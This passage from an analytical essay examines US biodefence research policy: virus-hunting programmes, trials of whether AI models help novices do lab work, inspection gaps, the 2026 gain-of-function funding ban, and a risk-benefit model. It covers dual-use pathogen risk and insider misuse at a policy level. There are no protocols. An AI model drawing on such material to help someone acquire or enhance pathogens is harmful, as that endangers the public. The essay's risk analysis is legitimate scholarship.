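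Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the ranking. An attacker cannot tell which of thousands of obscure animal viruses, if any, would spread among people. A programme that tests them and publishes the results with the genetic sequences does that research for the attacker. Esvelt argued that thousands of people already had the skills to make such a virus from its published sequence. If he is right, the danger comes from combining a public list with a trained workforce, and the need for tacit knowledge offers little protection because those people already have it.

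Defenders of this research usually reply that these viruses threaten people whether or not scientists identify them, and that ignorance of them also does harm. This is a good argument for sampling and for local diagnostic laboratories, but a weaker one for ranking the viruses and publishing the results. Natural spillovers happen without any list, so publishing one is justified only if it saves enough lives through vaccines or prevention to outweigh the new opportunity for misuse. If the virologists' criticism is correct, the list would save few lives, which strengthens the objection about misuse.

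PREDICT's main funding ended in 2019, apart from a short extension during the Covid-19 emergency. Senators and biosecurity officials inside the government criticised DEEP VZN, and USAID ended it in 2023, well before its five years were up. The programme stopped before anyone could compare its results with either side's predictions, so the decision did little to resolve their disagreement.

### Whether AI weakens the skill barrier

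The need for tacit knowledge protects against outsiders only while they cannot get expert help. AI chatbots might now provide that help by answering questions and diagnosing mistakes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks. The group randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies add to block dangerous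 requests. Without being taught how, participants had to complete a series of tasks that together resembled the production of a virus.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers assumed AI would more than double the success rate, and outside experts and experienced forecasters expected much the same.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
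|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely for these models and these users.

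Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members who learned to grow cells did so about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That fits the tacit-knowledge argument, since videos show how a procedure is done rather than only describing it.

The gain is much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

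The gap between the two studies could mean that hands-on skill is a barrier AI cannot remove, or that the 2025 models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat records and notebooks from one of the trial's harder tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41 per cent.

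Much of what looked like failure at the bench was failure in planning, where better models should help most. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The 41 per cent success rate among people with a workable plan probably overestimates how many would succeed if everyone had one, since people who worked out the right plan may also have been better at the bench. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed, so tacit knowledge may still matter a lot.

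A new trial could separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models by mid-November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study of whether the AI company's new model helped a novice to plan better than an existing one did. The study involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Britain's AI Security Institute is more worried than the 2025 trial would suggest. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The internal studies matter more, because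 AI was already known to help with writing plans, but outsiders need the full results to judge them.

Automation could remove the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI systems turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when machines failed. The user needs less skill, but the laboratory's staff still have to provide theirs, and they can refuse to help.

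A larger gain for novices would not raise the overall danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold gain in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because an attacker also needs material, a motive and time.

People with basic university training in biology may warrant more attention than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they may gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. The 2025 trial found no sign that prior experience affected how much participants benefited, but it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work. Someone with years of experience in a high-containment laboratory would be better able than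 any of the trial's participants to use good advice and discard bad advice.

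## Whether oversight has kept up with funding

Extra laboratories, shipments and trained people add less risk if someone competent checks on them. But governments may pay for new laboratories without paying for more inspectors, so inspectors visit each site less often. Oversight may be weak from the start if the agency that funds the research also polices it, since its staff may hesitate to stop work their managers want to succeed.

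### How often inspectors visit

Suppose that each site occasionally develops a serious lapse, such as a freezer anyone can open, which lasts until an inspector finds it. If inspectors visit every G years and miss nothing, a lapse lasts G ÷ 2 years on average, because it is equally likely to begin at any point between two visits. G is the number of sites, S, divided by the number of inspections a year, I. If each site develops r lapses a year, the expected number of open lapses at any moment is:

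S × r × (S ÷ 2I) = rS² ÷ 2I

If the number of inspections stays fixed, the number of open lapses grows with the square of the number of sites. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of institutions with registered level-3 laboratories rose by 46 per cent. Without more inspections, open lapses would have more than doubled.

Inspectors also miss lapses, as they did at Texas A&M. If inspections are G years apart and each has probability d of finding a given lapse, the lapse lasts G × (1/d − 1/2) years on average. Lapses last three times as long when inspectors find only half of them at each visit as when they find them all, so the quality of a visit can matter as much as its frequency.

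The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, and it had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024. If each report covers one visit, institutions were inspected about once every 17 months on average. At that rate, a lapse would last an average of about eight months if inspectors caught every lapse, and about two years if each visit caught only half of them. The number of registered institutions has fallen by two-fifths since early 2009, so unless the number of inspections fell at least as much, each institution is now inspected more often than it was then.

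The program's summary doesn't include the number of inspectors or their budget, and mainly measures how quickly they write up their visits. Inspectors sent 88 per cent of reports within the target of 30 working days. Of the 20 late reports, 19 were delayed by a 43-day lapse in federal funding that autumn. Inspectors made only two findings that required immediate action, which could mean that most laboratories are in good order or that inspectors seldom notice the worst problems.

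### What auditors found

The health department's inspector general audited 15 universities and found that 11 did not fully comply with the select agent rules. This is worrying because universities added more registered laboratories than any other type of institution, but the result is hard to interpret. Breaches can range from an incomplete access log to an unlocked freezer. Even if the 15 were a random sample, the share of all universities in breach could have been anywhere from 45 to 92 per cent. The rules on possession and use were also new, so there is no earlier audit to show whether universities had become more careless as they expanded.

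GAO recommended in 2009 that a single body determine how many high-containment laboratories the country needed, what risk they posed together and what oversight they required, because no agency was assessing the combined risk of their expansion. In November 2017 GAO told a House subcommittee that the government still had not chosen such a body. GAO had also assessed the Federal Select Agent Program against five elements of effective oversight and found that it fell short on all five.

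| What oversight needs | What GAO found in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Independence | CDC and USDA both had laboratories registered with the program they ran |
| Ability to review the work | The program had not formally assessed which activities posed the highest risk |
| Technical expertise | The program had hired more staff, but gaps in the workforce and training remained |
| Transparency | The program had published more since 2016, but still only limited information |
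| Power to enforce the rules | The program had the power, but was still trying to use it more clearly and consistently |

The program's two agencies also had no joint plan for the inspectors it needed. That makes it harder to know whether staffing kept up, since nobody had decided how many inspectors would be enough.

The criticism most relevant to misuse came from many experts and laboratory representatives, who told GAO that inspectors spent too long counting vials and reading inventory records. The experts said this did little to prevent theft, since an inventory cannot reveal that someone has taken a small sample from a vial. Inspectors were therefore spending much of their limited time on a control that works poorly against a skilled insider.

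Inspectors also work from a register, which doesn't list material that nobody knows about. In July 2014, staff found decades-old vials of smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration storage room on the NIH campus. More frequent visits to registered freezers would not have revealed the vials sooner. In November 2016, the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had been mistakenly sending a toxic form of ricin to one of the department's training centres since 2011. According to GAO, nobody fell seriously ill or died in either case.

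By 2017 the government had addressed some of GAO's earlier complaints, including duplicate inspections. GAO reported that the health and agriculture departments accepted all 11 of its new recommendations, including that they assess the program's conflicts of interest and direct inspections at the riskiest activities. The program had begun work on a joint strategic plan that summer. But the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that there was still no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governing laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. The select agent rules are a partial exception, but they cover only listed agents.

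### Agencies that police themselves

CDC enforces the select agent rules, but it also works with select agents and had an anthrax accident in 2014. USDA leads the inspections of CDC's laboratories to reduce this conflict of interest. GAO found that the select agent program generally took such steps only after others had raised concerns, and that it had not formally assessed whether they were enough. This flaw in the program's organisation does not prove that inspectors were lenient.

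The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that handle pathogens but owns none of them.

Another conflict arises because NIH both pays for much of the country's pathogen research and sets safety conditions for the institutions it supports. It must judge whether a project it has already chosen as good science is too dangerous to support. NIAID, part of NIH, had paid for both of the H5N1 experiments that alarmed the government's biosecurity advisers in 2011.

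### Rules on risky experiments, 2012 to 2025

The select agent rules control who may hold a pathogen, but most of them do little to regulate scientists' attempts to modify it. The government oversaw such work mainly through conditions on its grants.

In 2012 the US government issued a policy for overseeing federally funded dual-use research, legitimate research whose results someone could also use to do harm. In February 2013 it released two more documents, covering H5N1 among other agents. Influenza researchers had ended their voluntary pause only the month before, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. A 2014 policy added duties for universities and other institutions. From October 2014 the government also withheld new funding from experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

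That pause ended in December 2017, when the health department issued rules for deciding whether to fund such work. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, two scientists who advise the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak. The department still decided whether experiments it might fund were safe enough.

The White House merged these policies in May 2024. The new version covered dual-use research and "gain-of-function" research, which changes a pathogen in ways that could make it more dangerous, and sent more studies to special review. It was still narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the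 old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Institutions had already prepared for the 2024 version. He also directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for certain research abroad. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work on 7 May, and in June its *Implementation Update* (2025) explained to researchers how the agency would terminate or suspend existing projects. The agriculture department set its own cut-off at 20 June, according to USDA's *Notice* (2025).

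The replacement was due in early September 2025 and came more than ten months late. Supporters of strict controls had expected quick action because both Kennedy and Bhattacharya had criticised gain-of-function research. Reason (2025) noted that both men had asserted that such research created the Covid-19 virus, a claim that remains in dispute. During the delay, scientists faced a broadly defined ban without a finished system for deciding which experiments it covered.

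### What the 2026 policy bans

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for two kinds of work. The White House science office approved the policy on 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July.

The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research applies when a project meets two conditions. It must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of one. In brief, these are:

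- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent.

The project must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses in agricultural trade.

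The other ban covers life sciences research in countries "of concern" and research outside the United States by institutions or people of concern. Officials must publish lists of them. For work in other countries where oversight may be inadequate, the funding agency assesses the risk case by case.

The older policies relied on lists of pathogens, while this one depends on what an experiment might produce. A list is easy to apply but misses anything new. The new approach can cover unlisted organisms but leaves more room for disagreement about what counts. The policy explicitly includes "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules.

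The policy bans funding, so an institution with no federal money can still legally do the work. Such institutions are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent controls. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a new law.

### Who reviews an experiment, and how the rules are enforced

A project that might lead to one of the seven outcomes, but does not clearly do so, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and can still receive money. It goes through several steps:

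1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposal falls into either category and confirms the answer in writing. A designated official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If it might be dangerous, the scientist and a panel at the institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The panel needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
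3. The funding agency checks the answers, including answers of "no". If it is considering the project for funding, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
4. A single review board for the whole federal government examines the project, ideally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.
5. If the agency funds the project, the institution's panel checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

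The board would reduce the conflict of interest, because an agency could no longer rely only on its own view of a project it wants to support. But federal agencies set up the board, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. It is therefore less independent than a regulator with its own legal powers.

The system also depends heavily on the lead scientist's first answer. The board may audit up to 25 per cent of "no" answers each year, but there is no minimum. A scientist who falsely answers "no" would therefore face at most a one-in-four chance of a random audit, although the agency might still notice.

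The policy tries to deter lying by allowing agencies to withdraw money immediately and bar offenders from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies can also hold an institution responsible for an employee's violation. If an experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Funding contracts must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) points out that this could expose institutions to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtain it dishonestly. It also lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. A colleague who knows about a false answer could have a financial reason to reveal it, and that risk may deter more people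 than the audits do.

### Defence work, AI and insiders

Work on vaccines, treatments and other protection against biological weapons remains legal. Potential dangerous gain-of-function research can also get a faster review if it responds to a declared health or farming emergency or is "critical to national security". After consulting the White House science office and the national security adviser, the head of an agency can request a review within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks. The agency that wants the work makes that first judgement, so the conflict of interest is strongest for the defence projects at the centre of this dispute. Still, the same board reviews these requests, and the rules also apply to scientists in government laboratories.

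The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Otherwise, scientists may use federal money to develop AI models for biology, and even to design new biological agents on a computer. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent or alter an existing one. The science office will convene a group to monitor AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

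There is a case for applying the policy only to physical work, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and banning such designs would restrict a great deal of ordinary research. But once someone publishes a design, people outside the federal funding system can try to make it, and the policy does not apply to them. Nextgov also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed an open letter the month before asking lawmakers to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Such screening would apply to customers with or without federal grants.

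The policy does little about misuse by insiders. A project's safety plan can limit who enters the laboratory or handles materials. Applicants must name key staff and disclose outside funding, which might reveal a foreign government's influence. Existing checks on individuals continue under the select agent rules, but the policy adds no background checks, no continuing checks on staff and no two-person rule. It relies on scientists to report their own projects, and a scientist planning misuse would have a strong reason to lie.

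An effective ban would still limit the harm an insider could do. If funded scientists made fewer enhanced pathogens, a malicious colleague would have fewer to steal and fewer results to copy. This would make the worst attacks less severe, but it wouldn't change how many people have access or how trustworthy they are. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) includes protection against insiders among 11 recommended parts of a national system. But it places that recommendation in its weakest category of evidence and warns that screening could discriminate.

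### How scientists responded

The government's health preparedness office, ASPR, promised "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), but many scientists found the policy unclear. Lipsitch, who supports strict controls, said the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Another scientist quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) suspected the government wanted to discourage infectious disease research in general. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers had made similar complaints about the executive order in May 2025, so another 14 months of work did not resolve them.

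The text supports Lipsitch's complaint. It lets agencies fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, but its definition of the required safety plan says the plan must not be a way to allow such research. This could mean that a scientist must redesign the experiment until the danger is gone, or that the board may approve some remaining risk. One passage requires a review panel only at institutions whose work might be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution with federal life sciences funding. The second requirement would create new panels at many institutions that have never handled a dangerous pathogen.

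The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to the bans themselves. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued for investing in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease. ASM represents many of the affected scientists, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its members also know the work better than most.

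Wain-Hobson (2026), who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, supported the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He read it as banning experiments like the H5N1 ones and the re-creation of the 1918 influenza virus, and praised it for giving lead scientists direct responsibility. He also welcomed case-by-case review of the grey areas, because no list could cover everything that biologists might discover. Lipsitch worries about the same flexibility. A vague rule could work well if applied by careful reviewers, but their quality will matter more than the wording.

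### What has happened since July 2026

The ban had little immediate effect because the riskiest projects had already stopped. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold, even those the review board might approve, until the board exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The hold includes research suspended since June 2025 (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). Counting from 20 July, the board was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage in the policy allows 180 days for guidance. Neither the board nor NIH's guidance appears to be public yet.

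NIH has also proposed to widen its ordinary safety rules, which currently cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, would extend them to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. Institutions that receive NIH money would have to report every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4, including possible exposures, even if the organism was unmodified. NIH would approve a written assurance from each institution every four years, according to NIH's summary of changes (2026).

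The change would partly close a gap GAO identified by covering laboratories that work with natural pathogens outside the select agent list, such as West Nile virus. It would still leave out institutions without NIH support, and NIH would be overseeing research that it funds. The proposal is mainly about accidents, so any benefit against misuse would come indirectly, through better knowledge of what laboratories are doing.

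### An independent regulator, or lighter rules

Supporters of an independent regulator want someone outside the funding agencies to make the difficult decisions. Some researchers were already asking for this in 2024, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted by SEJ (2024). The Risky Research Review Act, a bill in Congress, would create a security board within the executive branch to review federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. Unlike a funding agency, such a board could refuse a project without giving up results it wanted. A regulator with broader powers could also oversee privately funded work and assess the combined risk of all the laboratories, a question GAO raised that remains unanswered.

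An independent regulator has drawbacks too. It takes the blame when an experiment goes wrong but gets little credit for a vaccine, so it may reject too much research. It also needs specialists, many of whom work in the laboratories it would oversee. GAO found that regulators in Great Britain and Canada focus on biosafety, although they cover all potentially hazardous pathogens and inspect riskier laboratories more closely. Copying them might prevent more accidents without making it much harder to steal a pathogen and misuse it.

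Opponents of heavier rules say that scientists will hide the work or move it somewhere less safe. Moving it would make things worse overall only if it were common or made the work much more dangerous. Suppose a share m of the forbidden experiments moves beyond the regulator's reach, where each is k times as risky. The rule raises total risk only if m × k is greater than 1. If experiments elsewhere are three times as risky, more than a third would have to move for total risk to rise.

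Nobody has measured m for gain-of-function research. About 200 institutions destroyed or transferred their select agents after the 2002 law instead of registering, which shows that rules can make institutions give up dangerous work. Some of the material went to registered institutions, where inspectors could check it. Culp found little sign of a "brain drain" from infectious disease research, which is also evidence against a large-scale departure of scientists, but none of the rules he studied banned whole types of experiment. The 2026 ban gives scientists a stronger reason to leave, especially those with access to private or foreign money.

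There is better evidence that institutions hide problems. Texas A&M failed to report an infection it knew about, and eight of 21 institutions told the health department's inspector general that fear of the consequences could discourage reporting. The new policy may make this worse, because it penalises scientists who fail to recognise that an experiment has become dangerous as well as those who conceal it. A scientist who notices the danger late could lose years of funding by admitting it. Agencies could reduce the temptation to hide it by promising in their guidance to treat prompt, honest reports much more leniently than concealment.

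## Whether the defensive benefits outweigh the added risk

No system of oversight removes the added risk completely, so the programme's benefits must be large enough to justify the risk that remains. Most of the claimed benefits are medical: vaccines, treatments, diagnostic tests, and laboratories that can respond when a natural outbreak begins. These benefits are better documented than the added risk, but it is often unclear how much the expansion after 2001 contributed to them.

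### The defenders' case

A few months after the FBI accused Ivins, five members of NSABB defended the field in an editorial that gave their personal views. Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues (2008), in *Biodefense Research*, argued that the country clearly needed protection against biological weapons, and that the research was useful even if no attack ever came. Work on anthrax had taught scientists more about the immune system and natural diseases such as tuberculosis, and studies of its toxin had suggested new ways to treat cancer. The new laboratories and trained staff could be used to study any infectious disease. They accepted that a determined person might use research to do harm, but thought the greater risk came from outside laboratories. They also feared that politicians would respond to one incident with rules onerous enough to cripple American science.

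The editorial estimates neither the benefits nor the risks. Its authors also had a stake in the field, since one had commanded the Army's infectious disease institute and others ran research groups. They wrote that the damage would be "infinitely greater" if one incident, whatever its extent, led to crippling regulation, which is hard to accept if the incident is a pandemic.

The case for government funding is also stronger because companies have little reason to develop a drug for a disease that may never strike, when the government is often the only likely buyer. ASPR's *Project BioShield* gives this as the reason for promising manufacturers several years of funding. Vaccines also take years to develop, so a government that waits for an attack will have none ready for the first victims.

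Defence research might prevent some attacks by making attackers easier to identify. Genetic tests in the anthrax investigation led the FBI to Ivins's flask, although the tests alone could not prove where the spores came from. Better forensic methods would deter only attackers who care about being caught, and nobody has measured how many of those they deter.

### What the money produced

The clearest record of defensive benefits comes from Project BioShield, a fund that Congress created in 2004 to develop and buy medical products against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024), by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the government had used more than $12 billion to support 39 products. Three already had approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Of the other 36, 22 had since won approval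 and six were in late-stage development. These figures come from ASPR, which runs the programme, and they include products for radiation and chemical injuries, which are unrelated to pathogen research.

Doctors have used several of the biological products. ASPR lists an Ebola vaccine and treatment sent to outbreaks in Africa, a smallpox vaccine and two antivirals used against mpox, an antitoxin for natural cases of botulism, and antitoxins for anthrax infections of the skin. It lists no use against a biological attack. The FDA can approve such products based on animal tests, because it would be unethical to infect people with anthrax to test a drug. Estimates of how well the stockpile would protect people in an attack therefore rely partly on animal data.

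The best-documented success is Ervebo, the first approved Ebola vaccine. Canadian government scientists built it as a defence against bioterrorism, according to *Lessons Learned from the Development and Roll-Out of the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP Zaire ebolavirus* (Coller, Lapps and colleagues, 2022), a paper by employees of the vaccine's manufacturer, Merck. The Canadian government and the US Defense Department had also paid a contractor to make doses fit for human trials, so trials could begin in October 2014, near the peak of a West African epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved the vaccine in late 2019.

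More than 300,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo received Ervebo during the 2018–2020 outbreak, according to the trial protocol *Safety and immunogenicity of rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP vaccination*. From 2021 to July 2026, the international stockpile supplied over 56,000 doses for outbreaks and another 167,000 for preventive campaigns, according to allAfrica's *WHO and Africa CDC Welcome the Allocation of Ebola Vaccines*.

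The American expansion deserves only part of the credit for the vaccine, which began in a Canadian laboratory. *Current state of Ebola virus vaccines* notes that US Army scientists contributed to the early work, but clinical development stalled until the epidemic despite promising results in monkeys. Espeland, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Safeguarding against Ebola*, blamed the delay on insufficient money, uncertain regulatory requirements and the constraints of level-4 laboratories. They worked for the US agency that funds such products, so they had reason to ask for more money. But if they are right about the laboratories, a shortage of high-containment space also leads to deaths by delaying vaccines.

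### What outside reviewers found

In 2002 Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, set a target of producing a vaccine, a treatment and an adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens a vaccine) for each of about two dozen diseases within ten years, or around 70 products. Six years later manufacturers were making none commercially, according to Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*. NIAID's director of outside research said the country was still much better off, and pointed to new anthrax and smallpox vaccines in their final stages. Many experts had thought the target unrealistic from the start, so missing it is weak evidence that the money was wasted. BioShield's 22 approvals over the next 16 years look much better, but they are well short of 70 and include products for other kinds of threat.

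The smallpox vaccine in that article, from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, proved useful against mpox in 2022. The government had paid for and stockpiled the vaccine but was not ready to use it quickly. *Maintaining Warp Speed* (O'Leary, Barnes-Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that during the outbreak, officials had to negotiate bottling contracts they could have negotiated beforehand. The FDA had not inspected one of the factories, so doses from it were unusable in the United States until late July.

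O'Leary and colleagues drew on a 16-member task force from universities, companies, government and charities. They called the federal medical countermeasures system a "conductorless orchestra", in which agencies often did excellent work but failed to coordinate. They found that most of the approved products for biological threats were for diseases with recent emergencies, such as influenza, Ebola and Zika, and that products did not necessarily arrive in time to change the course of an epidemic. The National Academies' *Ensuring an Effective Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise* (2021) examined the same system, and Miceli's *HHS's Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Should Be Re-envisioned Post-COVID-19* (2021) called for it to be rethought.

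The Covid-19 vaccines were a much greater success. Operation Warp Speed, a separate federal effort, took them from research to use in under a year by starting large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. Biodefence agencies had supported some of the underlying technology, and *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, by staff of the agency that runs BioShield, credits the agency's investments with speeding up the response. But the government had to create a new organisation because the existing one was too slow. The technology also did not depend on thousands of people having access to anthrax or plague, so the vaccines do little to justify that part of the expansion.

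### A test for net harm

Suppose that without the expansion the chance of an attack in a given year is p, and that the expansion adds d to it. Suppose also that the expansion produces defences that cut the harm from any attack by a share r. If an attack without these defences would do an amount of harm H, the expected harm each year is:

- p × H without the expansion;
- (p + d) × (1 − r) × H with it.

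The expansion reduces expected harm only if:

r > d ÷ (p + d)

If p is 1 per cent and d is 0.5 per cent, r must be more than one third for expected harm to fall. At exactly one third, attacks are one and a half times as likely but each does two-thirds as much harm, so expected harm stays the same. The table keeps d fixed and varies p. All the figures are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of an attack without the expansion | Chance added by the expansion | Cut in harm needed to break even |
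|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 83% |

The programme is therefore easier to justify if the country already faces a serious threat from outside its laboratories. Bain and Cirincione (2006) argued in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* that it faced no such threat. They presented the work of Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist, and noted that fewer states had weapons programmes than 15 years earlier and that no state was known to have helped terrorists obtain biological weapons. If p is as low as they suggest, even a small d could outweigh the expansion's defensive benefits.

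Only the ratio of d to p matters, so the headcounts are a rough guide even though nobody knows d or p. If every attack came from an insider and each person's chance of attacking stayed the same, the 24 per cent growth in people with access between 2004 and 2008 would make d equal to 0.24p. The defences would then have to cut harm by 19 per cent to offset the added risk. If only half the original risk came from insiders, 11 per cent would be enough. A national stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics could plausibly cut harm that much for the agents it covers.

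The growth in access between 2001 and 2004 could change this result. Richard Ebright told Scientific American that the number of people and institutions with access to live, virulent bioweapons agents had risen 20- to 30-fold, to about 15,000 people and 400 institutions. If all the risk came from insiders, the defences would have to cut harm by at least 95 per cent to offset the increase. But a rise that large would mean that no more than 20 institutions had access before, and about 200 gave up their select agents after the 2002 law instead of registering. Ebright may have compared an early count of those holding the most dangerous strains with a later count of everyone on the register. The true increase was probably much smaller, although no official figure exists.

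### What the test leaves out

The test assumes that defences work equally well against every attack, but most vaccines protect against only one agent or a few closely related ones. If one agent accounts for a quarter of the expected harm, a vaccine that cuts the harm from that agent by 80 per cent reduces the total by only 20 per cent. The reduction is smaller if attackers switch to something else.

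The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is an example of this problem. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that the Ervebo vaccine was made for. There was no licensed vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo, and by the end of November it had killed more than 6,000 people among over 12,200 cases, according to a Reuters report, *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment and prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026). In August, WHO (2026) welcomed the release of Ervebo doses from the stockpile, but nobody knew whether they would protect people against this virus. Of the first 70,000 doses, 20,000 were for a trial to find out and 50,000 were for health workers and other frontline staff.

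An insider may also know which agents the defences cover and how well. Suppose the new defences do nothing against the attacks that the expansion adds, but cut the harm from all other attacks by r. Expected harm then falls only if p × r is greater than d. With p at 1 per cent and d at 0.5 per cent, r must be more than one half instead of one third. If the added attacks are also twice as harmful as the others, expected harm cannot fall, because r would have to be more than 100 per cent.

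The programme's benefits against natural disease can be enough to justify it, depending on how many people an attack would kill. If the expansion adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, it adds five expected deaths a year. Saving more than five people a year from natural disease would then justify it, even if the new defences were useless against attacks. If the attack would instead kill ten million people, the expansion adds 50,000 expected deaths a year. Preventing an epidemic as bad as the West African one every ten years would save about 1,100 lives a year, which easily outweighs five expected deaths but falls far short of 50,000.

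Whether the defensive benefits outweigh the added risk depends heavily on which organisms the programme uses. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so work on anthrax vaccines and drugs can probably justify a modest increase in the risk of misuse by an insider. Research that creates a virus able to start a pandemic needs much larger benefits to justify it. Critics doubted that the H5N1 bird flu experiments could offer such benefits.

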